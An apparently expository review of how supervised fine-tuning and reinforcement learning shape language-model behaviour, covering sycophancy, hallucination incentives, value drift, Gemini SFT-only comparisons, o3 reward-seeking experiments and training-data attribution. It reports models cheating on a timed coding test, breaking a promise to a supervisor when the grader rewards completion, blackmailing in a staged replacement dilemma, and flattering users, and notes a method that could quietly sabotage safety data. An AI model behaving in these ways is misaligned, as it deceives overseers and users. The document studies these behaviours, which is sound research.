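Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that three sets of human comparisons favoured agreement with the user only weakly, and often when the user was right. They then asked Claude to write scoring rules for an AI judge based on values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

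For each of 20 values, researchers trained one small Llama model with rules that emphasised the value and another with rules that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to produce it. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

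They also tested 14 assistants, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Preference training is standard at these companies, so the wide range suggests that sycophancy depends heavily on how a developer does this training. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate for every model, by an average of seven percentage points.

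### Why copying may teach a model to guess

In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the best-known argument that SFT encourages models to invent facts. He assumes that a base model already holds many facts with varying degrees of confidence, and that brief fine-tuning mostly teaches it to turn them into answers.

Suppose a user asks when a minor painter was born, and the expert's demonstration gives the exact date. If the model has already learned the date, it learns to report it when asked. If it hasn't, it can lower its loss only by raising the probability of a date it has no basis for. Over many such examples, it learns to give a specific date whether or not it has learned the right one.

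An "I don't know" demonstration can cause the opposite problem, by teaching a model that has learned the date to withhold it. The right demonstration depends on what the model has learned, which the expert can't see. Using a teacher model has the same difficulty, because the teacher has usually learned more than its student. This could help explain why Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models copied ChatGPT's confident style but got the facts wrong.

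Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

The expected reward for answering is positive only if p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. With c = 3, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Nobody has to know in advance which facts the model has learned, as long as someone can check its answers.

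RLHF does not automatically reward a model for saying "I don't know" when it is unsure. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a correct answer scores two points above "I don't know", and a wrong one scores one point below it. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever the model has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If raters can't recognise wrong answers at all, guessing always has the higher expected reward.

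### Testing the argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested part of Schulman's argument on Google's PaLM 2. They first gave the base model thousands of short factual questions to find out which it could answer correctly. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, varying the share of questions it had been unable to answer but keeping the total number of examples the same.

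The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did changing the answers to the unknown questions to "I don't know". Ouyang and colleagues' sixteen passes through their demonstrations may therefore have increased the risk of factual errors, even though raters liked the results.

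Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it lacks an answer. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, they changed how often each letter was correct, but only among training questions that were unfamiliar to the model. Its guesses on new unfamiliar questions followed the same pattern. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were "I don't know", the model learned to give that response instead of guessing.

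This supports Schulman's account of the mechanism but weakens his case against SFT, because a developer can test the model on each question before training and then adjust the demonstrations to what it can already answer. Kang and colleagues also found that reward models make mistakes about unfamiliar facts, and that scoring false claims too highly is especially harmful. They got more factual long answers from reinforcement learning by using a reward model designed to avoid overscoring such claims.

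In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. SFT can't be the original source of those errors, though it may make the model more likely to state them.

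*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep inventing facts because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. This is the reward in Schulman's argument, with the penalty c equal to t/(1 − t).

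OpenAI's summary of this work compares two of its models from 2025 on short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. A test that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher. If the test also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Reinforcement learning that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive to guess.

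The comparison of SFT and RLHF in InstructGPT also gave mixed results. When OpenAI announced the model in 2022, it reported that RLHF had raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 0.206 after SFT to 0.413. But on tasks where the answer should have used only information from the prompt, RLHF raised the share of answers with invented details from 7.8% to 17.2%.

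### Whether the data is to blame

Supporters of both methods can reply that the data is at fault. Demonstrations can teach flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations and rewrote them in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five existing assistants on the rewritten replies, without a reward model.

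The warm models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals, or better, so the fine-tuning process itself did not cause the extra mistakes. However, all five assistants were already finished products before this fine-tuning, and the warm demonstrations may have brought out behaviour learned in earlier preference training.

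Rewards can likewise encourage a model to admit doubt, as the scoring rules of Schulman and of Kalai and colleagues show, so it is hard to call flattery or invented facts an unavoidable result of either method. But SFT at best reproduces flattery at the rate found in its demonstrations, while RLHF can amplify it, as in the three-answer example. A modest bias in a reward therefore needs more attention than the same bias in demonstrations.

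Reinforcement learning has the advantage in teaching a model to admit doubt. Demonstrations of when to say "I don't know" fit only the model whose knowledge the developer measured, so the developer has to adjust them for the next model. A reward for accuracy works for any model, because each model learns from its own right and wrong answers. However, this requires a judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the people in Wen and colleagues' study, who had three minutes for each question, often could not.

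## Which training stage sets an assistant's values

Experiments on small open models and on Google's Gemini suggest that an assistant's opinions and habits come mostly from SFT on demonstrations, rather than from the preference training that follows. But experiments at OpenAI suggest that a long run of reinforcement learning can give a model aims that nobody demonstrated.

The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how the two contributions combine. Suppose an assistant either supports or opposes some policy when a user asks about it, and the reward model scores every supporting answer d points above every opposing one. Then

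log-odds of support after RLHF = log-odds of support after SFT + d/β

If d is zero, preference training leaves the opinion from SFT unchanged. But strong optimisation magnifies small preferences here too. If raters choose the supporting answer 55% of the time, d is 0.2, and at β = 0.1 support rises from 30% to 76%.

### Opinions on contested topics

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions through both stages. They started from Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and adapted 550 questions from the PRISM conversations, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the position at issue. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

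A model's "value" on a topic is then the average probability of each stance over 50 questions. This definition is narrow because it captures only what a model says when asked for its view. A model can endorse a principle in conversation but ignore it in its actions, as Baines and colleagues' trading dispatcher did.

SFT changed the stances quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a language model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

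In both cases the model's stances moved towards those in its training data. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach general instruction-following, and probably few realise they are also choosing a set of political opinions.

The neutral answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on preferences, so some of the values learned through SFT here may have come from RLHF.

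Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two popular sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. They conclude that preference training "rarely realigns" the values from SFT. Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut:

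| Topic and method | Change in support | Change in neutral | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change, PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change, DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Climate change, SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13. But on climate change, SimPO produced a shift of 0.27. That is larger than the 0.15 by which SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration, which Bhatia and colleagues count as evidence that SFT strongly sets values. The direction of the shift also depended on the method. PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO, trained on the same comparisons, mostly turned them into opposing ones. Preference training usually moved opinions less than SFT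 on WildChat did, but the paper's description elsewhere of "minimal to no" change is too strong.

They attribute the smaller changes to the comparisons containing little information about values. The preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so d in the formula above is close to zero. But it may not be exactly zero, and even a 55% preference can matter under strong optimisation, so a very small gap is compatible with the larger numbers in the table.

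To test this explanation, they compared pairs of answers that differed widely. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and another opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answers as preferred in the other.

DPO now had a large effect. When the supporting answers were preferred, support for immigration shifted by 0.53. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved towards them but did not adopt opposition as its main stance, so SFT still had some influence. SimPO had a smaller effect, a shift of 0.15 towards support.

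PPO, the method closest to standard RLHF, hardly moved the model in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had shifted support for immigration by 0.11 on ordinary comparisons, where the gap was supposed to be tiny. Perhaps the reward models differed in how well they detected stances. Still, the experiment shows that preference training can override much of what a model learned in SFT, given the right data and algorithm, neither of which is guaranteed.

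### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

Bhatia and colleagues used small models and public datasets. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026 by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made a similar comparison on commercial models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them SFT on Gemini's own data mixture. They then compared the results with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

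Besides an existing public benchmark, the team used four kinds of test:

- ethical dilemmas in a single prompt, scored for wrong decisions and for signs that the model recognised a test
- harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful, to measure unsafe answers and needless refusals
- a programming task in which the model could cheat
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with other models checking the answers and reasoning for various kinds of bad behaviour

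The SFT-only and released models had "remarkably similar" scores across these tests, which surprised the team. In the programming test, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it couldn't edit. The SFT-only models cheated about as often as the released ones, even though they had never earned a reward for beating such a script, at least not in their own training. This result is interesting because people usually blame cheating on reinforcement learning.

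Google DeepMind presents this as an informal update and warns that it may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. The team credits pretraining and SFT together. This comparison can't show how much each contributes because it includes no results for the models before SFT.

Separating the two would be difficult in any case. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a "mid-training" stage that overlaps heavily with SFT and already contains worked reasoning. Lambert thinks it is unclear whether the leading companies still have a true base model, one with little ability to reason step by step.

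Another reader asked what the team meant by SFT. The term could mean training on a fixed set of answers from other sources, or any training with the ordinary next-token loss, including training on a model's own answers written under special instructions. If some of the demonstrations came from an earlier Gemini that had been through reinforcement learning, the SFT-only models would have picked up some effects of that reinforcement learning by copying its answers. The result would still show that running reinforcement learning on these particular models changed little, but it wouldn't show that a company could do without reinforcement learning.

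A third question was whether the team used exactly the same data and settings as the SFT stage of the released models. If these differed, some of the similarity could be a coincidence, although that seems unlikely across so many tests.

In the bluntest reply, one reader suggested that "perhaps your post-training team is just bad at safety RL". On this view, the comparison reflects Google's priorities and shows very little about what reinforcement learning can do. The same reader suspected that the tests miss whatever reinforcement learning does change. It is also hard to argue from anecdotes. This reader cited Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an example of poor reinforcement learning, but another pointed to speculation that Sydney had only been through SFT.

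The formula makes the objection about weak safety training plausible. If Gemini's rewards seldom distinguished safe from unsafe answers, reinforcement learning would have done little to make the model more or less safe. When Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly, the model's conduct improved broadly, so reinforcement learning can change a model's values if developers design the rewards to do so.

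Google concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) explains that the company's safety team used to avoid working on current Gemini models because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now works on them because it thinks they are similar enough to the models that will speed up AI research for improvements to carry over. The summary also lists a study of why simple filters on SFT data fail to remove unwanted safety properties. A developer can evidently know that a trait comes from SFT without knowing which demonstrations caused it.

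The finding also affects how researchers experiment. If reinforcement learning doesn't change a property, they can test a safety measure on a model before that stage and save most of the computing. For example, Lambert reports that Reflection, an American AI company, pretrained its open model Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips of the same type for another four. A July follow-up to the Gemini post, *Why study alignment interventions on pre-RL checkpoints?*, is about this kind of experiment. Anthropic's results give this approach some support, since the benefits of its constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

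### Learning to please the grader

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new aims comes from capability training rather than RLHF. In capability training, a model practises tasks such as coding, and automatic checks usually supply the reward. RLHF bases its reward on human preferences, so it can directly favour politeness, caution or a political stance. Capability training mostly does not reward such qualities, but it runs for much longer than RLHF and gives the model many more chances to learn what its grader rewards.

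Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied several successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a single capability training run with no safety training. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4".

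Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, which means choosing actions based on what the model expects the grader to reward. It differs from reward hacking, which a model may do from habit without representing a grader at all, as when it has learned to skip difficult software tests. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that values honesty and one that seeks a high score for honesty will act alike on an ordinary test. Telling the model in the prompt that its grader has some odd preference doesn't help much, because a capable model may recognise the trick.

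Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to change what the model had learned about its grader. They started with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to write an ordinary loop or a list comprehension, a more compact way of doing the same thing in Python. One copy of the model read invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

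grader gap = rate(grader favours comprehensions) − rate(grader favours loops)

where each rate is the share of comprehensions in that copy's code, and the leadership always wants the opposite of the grader. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100.

The conflict is needed because a model that reads only about the grader's taste might write comprehensions to please users, assuming they share that taste. Højmark and colleagues also set up conflicts between the grader and users, between the grader and a fictional EU law, and between these other authorities.

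The grader gap tended to rise from early to late versions of o3. The gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whoever its documents mentioned.

The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the paper on the same experiments, gives these rates:

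| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when its documents said that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who gave both versions an obvious honesty test might therefore conclude that reinforcement learning had made the model more trustworthy.

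The Gemini comparison tested how the models behaved, and two models can behave alike for different reasons. Similar scores are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning did not change Gemini's behaviour in those situations, but weaker evidence that it left the model's aims unchanged.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points on comprehensions, while a copy that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86. The gap changed much less for a copy of another open model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this copy had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

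The missing safety training is a limitation that readers of the longer write-up, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, raised. Such training might teach a model to put its developer's wishes first. However, one reader pointed out that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training and still leaned towards the grader. The same reader quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes an experiment that suppressed the models' internal signs of awareness of a grader. This mostly changed style and presentation, and did not produce any serious misbehaviour.

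The result may also be specific to OpenAI's training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but the code and data are public, and Olmo's training is far better documented than o3's. The difference may be because Olmo's reinforcement learning was shorter or less varied, though nobody has tested this.

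### Why some traits spread

The leading theory of how reward-seeking develops predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. The theory is set out in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), in which van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood examine why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, breaks the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures and measures each one.

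An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis: enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, no matter how rare it is at the start.

As a simplified example, suppose a model uses a task-specific trick 100 times as often as it reasons about the grader, and both work equally well. Suppose also that the whole training run multiplies the weight of a habit that is useful throughout by e⁶, or about 400. If there is only one task, both habits grow equally and the ratio stays at 100 to 1.

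If the same amount of training is spread over ten tasks that each need a different trick, each trick gets a tenth of the practice and grows only by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. Reasoning about the grader earns reward on all ten tasks, so it still grows by a factor of about 400 and ends up more than twice as common as the trick. This assumes the habit carries over fully from one task to the next, which may not happen in real models.

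The prediction creates a dilemma for developers, because varied training also makes a model useful on unfamiliar tasks. It could also apply to RLHF, where one reward model scores answers to every kind of prompt, so a general strategy for getting high scores might work on all of them. Sycophancy could be a mild form of this strategy. But van der Weij and colleagues' prediction concerns reinforcement learning in general, and the o3 experiments do not test RLHF.

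SFT still matters in this account because it sets how common each trait is when reinforcement learning begins. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using the SFT version of a model to forecast how reinforcement learning will change it. Whether a behaviour will spread or fade can be predicted from how often it appears after SFT and how much better than average it scores under the reward.

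A trait may spread even when it has no effect on the reward. The formula at the start implies that the odds should stay the same in that case, but real training reinforces whichever successful answers the model happens to try, and *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* finds that this favours habits the model already has. In its example, a model can complete a coding task in a happy or a distressed manner for the same reward, and whichever manner it starts with can become more pronounced. Demonstrations would then influence even those traits of the assistant that nobody thought to reward.

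Demonstrations fix some parts of an assistant's character more firmly than others. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that early post-training constrains an assistant's honesty much less than its helpfulness, so honesty can change more once training rewards only outcomes. The late version of o3, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it thought the grader wanted, fits that description.

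Google could test whether reinforcement learning has also changed Gemini's aims without changing its scores on the safety tests. Its team already has SFT-only and released versions of the same models, and could compare them using the synthetic documents that Højmark and colleagues have published. If the released version followed its grader's preferences much more closely than the SFT-only version did, reinforcement learning would have changed the model's aims.

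## How far the training signal can be read and checked

Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini models suggests that an assistant's habits come largely from SFT. To control those habits through the demonstrations, a developer has to work out which qualities the data reinforces and predict what a model will learn from it. Reading the demonstrations and deleting the bad ones may not be enough.

SFT trains the model to copy the full text of each demonstration, so a person can read the demonstrations to see what behaviour is being trained. Comparisons are harder to interpret because they usually leave out the rater's reasons. A rater who prefers a response correcting the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains may care about accuracy or may simply like the response's length or tone. Only a pattern across many comparisons can separate these explanations.

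Predicting what a model will learn is difficult with either kind of data. In several recent experiments, models picked up traits from demonstrations that looked harmless, or kept a trait after developers had deleted the examples that showed it.

### Scores without reasons

A reward model is harder to inspect than the comparisons it learns from. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's score doesn't show which qualities of an answer produced it. A developer who sees a score of 2 can't tell whether it reflects the answer's accuracy, its confidence or its bullet points.

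Some of those qualities should not matter. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July 1776 as the date when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The researchers then added a sentence to the correct answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe. With these additions, the reward model preferred the wrong date.

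Replacing a few words with synonyms could also reverse a reward model's preference. The researchers found these cases by repeatedly rewriting the words that most affected the score, so their examples don't show how often ordinary changes of wording have this effect. But RLHF, like their search, uses the score to choose wording, because it trains the assistant to find wording that scores well.

Researchers can look inside a reward model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers, from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. People can often say what a single feature responds to, such as refusals or emojis.

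Shi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on small safety reward models and looked for the features whose activity differed most between winning and losing answers. The top-ranked feature, out of 16,384, responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

Researchers used 32 safety features to rank the comparisons in a preference dataset. Removing the lowest-ranked comparisons improved the safety scores of newly trained reward models. Reversing the labels on a small number of the highest-ranked ones sharply lowered safety scores but left scores for ordinary chat almost unchanged. The same method could therefore help someone sabotage a dataset without the damage showing up in general tests.

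### What raters reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use sparse autoencoders on the comparisons instead of the reward model. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active in a typical pair.
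2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of it. A second language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate with its activity.
3. They estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning.

The formula for the last step is

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

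where z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the raters' choices. Including length stops a feature from getting credit just because long answers tend to have more of it.

The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, so a developer can check which preferences a set of answer pairs could reveal before paying anyone to judge them. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally formal, the comparisons can't show whether raters like formality.

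Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model was prompted to write four answers with "diverse values", and these differ more in substance.

Movva and colleagues analysed these two datasets and five others: votes from LMArena (a website where people compare chatbots), HH-RLHF, votes on Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture of comparisons for Tulu 3. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows how some features changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

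| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
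| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

The strongest preference among LMArena users was against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was most active and found that one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets, as many do, trains the reward model on contradictory preferences about safety.

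The sustainability result shows why a developer still has to read the examples. About three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result. In the examples, sustainability usually had little to do with what the user had asked. A reward model trained on this data might still learn to mark down answers about the environment when the user wants them.

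On average, these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices, so they capture much but not all of what the comparisons reward. Annotators had explained their choices for some Community Alignment comparisons, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method finds correlations and can't prove that a feature caused anyone's choice, although a reward model can learn from correlations just as easily as from causes.

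Movva and colleagues also used their results to repair the LMArena data. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was most active. A small reward model trained on the corrected data chose the safe answer in 46.2% of cases on a standard test, up from 8.9%. Guessing would give 25%. The model's accuracy in other areas stayed about the same.

The 37% safety gain the paper describes is a rise of 37 percentage points in the reward model's accuracy. It doesn't measure how much safer an assistant trained with that reward model would be, and the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

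### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful behaviour in a finished assistant back to its training data. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, used OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, because its developers had released versions from before and after DPO.

The DPO version answered some harmful requests that the SFT version refused, but only when the request included an instruction about format. For example, the DPO version answered a prompt that asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor, while the SFT version refused. Both versions refused the same request without the word limit.

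To find the cause, the researchers had both versions answer 150 such prompts. They fed the answers through the SFT model, averaged its internal states over each answer, and subtracted the state for the refusal from the state for the harmful answer. The average of these differences is a direction, b, that represents the change in behaviour. They then gave each training comparison the score

cos(h(winner) − h(loser), b)

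where h is the SFT model's average internal state for an answer. The cosine is 1 if the comparison pushes the model in exactly the direction of the harmful change, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if it pushes the opposite way.

In the highest-scoring comparisons, the preferred answer was mostly the one that complied with the request. For example, one prompt asked for a crude comic trading card about a real American football player, and the preferred answer provided it while the other declined. In the lowest-scoring comparisons in the same dataset, the preferred answer was the refusal, sometimes of a fairly harmless request, such as one for a sarcastic review of a children's television show.

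The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO training:

| Change to the 378,000 comparisons | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring ones | 63% |
| Swap winner and loser in the 30,000 highest-scoring ones | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Swapping the labels lowered the model's mathematics score slightly, but removing the comparisons did not. Once Goodfire had found the direction b, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read every comparison. The two more expensive methods worked better than b when the researchers removed only a few comparisons, but worse when they removed 30,000.

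### Predicting the result before training

Tracing a behaviour in this way requires somebody to notice it first. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire project, try to predict what DPO will teach before it begins. They start from the formula for the RLHF optimum and treat the reward as a sum of separate parts, such as one for accuracy, one for warmth and one for formatting:

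log π(y | x) = log π_start(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y) + constant

Each part of the reward then has its own effect on the model, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. If bold text earns an accidental bonus of 0.2 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer with bold text, relative to an equally good answer without it, by e², or about 7.4. The formula assumes the parts are independent, but real qualities often aren't.

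The researchers looked for these parts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the SFT model. They measured whether each group of related features was more active in the winning or the losing answers. They applied this method to Dolci, the set of about 260,000 comparisons behind Olmo 3, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci to test the predictions.

Predictions about general changes were very accurate, with an R² of 0.9. Predictions about how the model would change on particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci, so it is weaker evidence about prompts unlike those in the dataset.

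Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the project, describes some of the surprises. Dolci rewarded compliance with harmful requests framed as fiction, and DPO did make the model less safe. Dolci also rewarded answers with links to resources on sensitive topics, and the trained model produced more links, almost all of them invented. The model also began to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, although its overall sycophancy hardly changed.

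The strangest group was requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Responses containing the scene won over polite refusals. Developers would be unlikely to test for this preference, so finding it shows the advantage of searching the data without a particular fault in mind.

Bhalla and colleagues had mixed success in preventing the faults they found. For safety, the best method was to measure how strongly an answer showed the unwanted quality, s, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward:

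r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

This made several models better at refusing harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's improvement in general ability. But of the four faults tied to particular kinds of prompt, only invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. The researchers deleted the fan fiction examples with a pattern-matching filter, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write fan fiction. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data, so the model may already have tended to write them before DPO.

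All this work depended on access to the data and the intermediate versions of the models. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, says it publishes every winning and losing response in Dolci, along with the training recipes. Outsiders can't run the same checks on a commercial assistant unless its developer gives them the same material.

### When deleting examples fails

Demonstrations should be easier to fix, since a developer can read each one and delete those that show an unwanted trait. In a follow-up to the Gemini comparison, Google DeepMind found that this works surprisingly badly. The team studied three traits that Gemini models had after SFT:

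- date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises a document from that year
- blackmail, in a modified version of the staged dilemma about an AI that faces replacement
- negative emotion, when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong

In one experiment, researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. The model showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference.

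Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. A teacher model's traits therefore don't all pass to the student in the same way.

The team then looked for the answers responsible. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date, and these turned out to control date confusion:

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Date confusion afterwards |
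|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |

The same pattern held for blackmail and the 5% of prompts whose answers involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting the answers had almost no effect.

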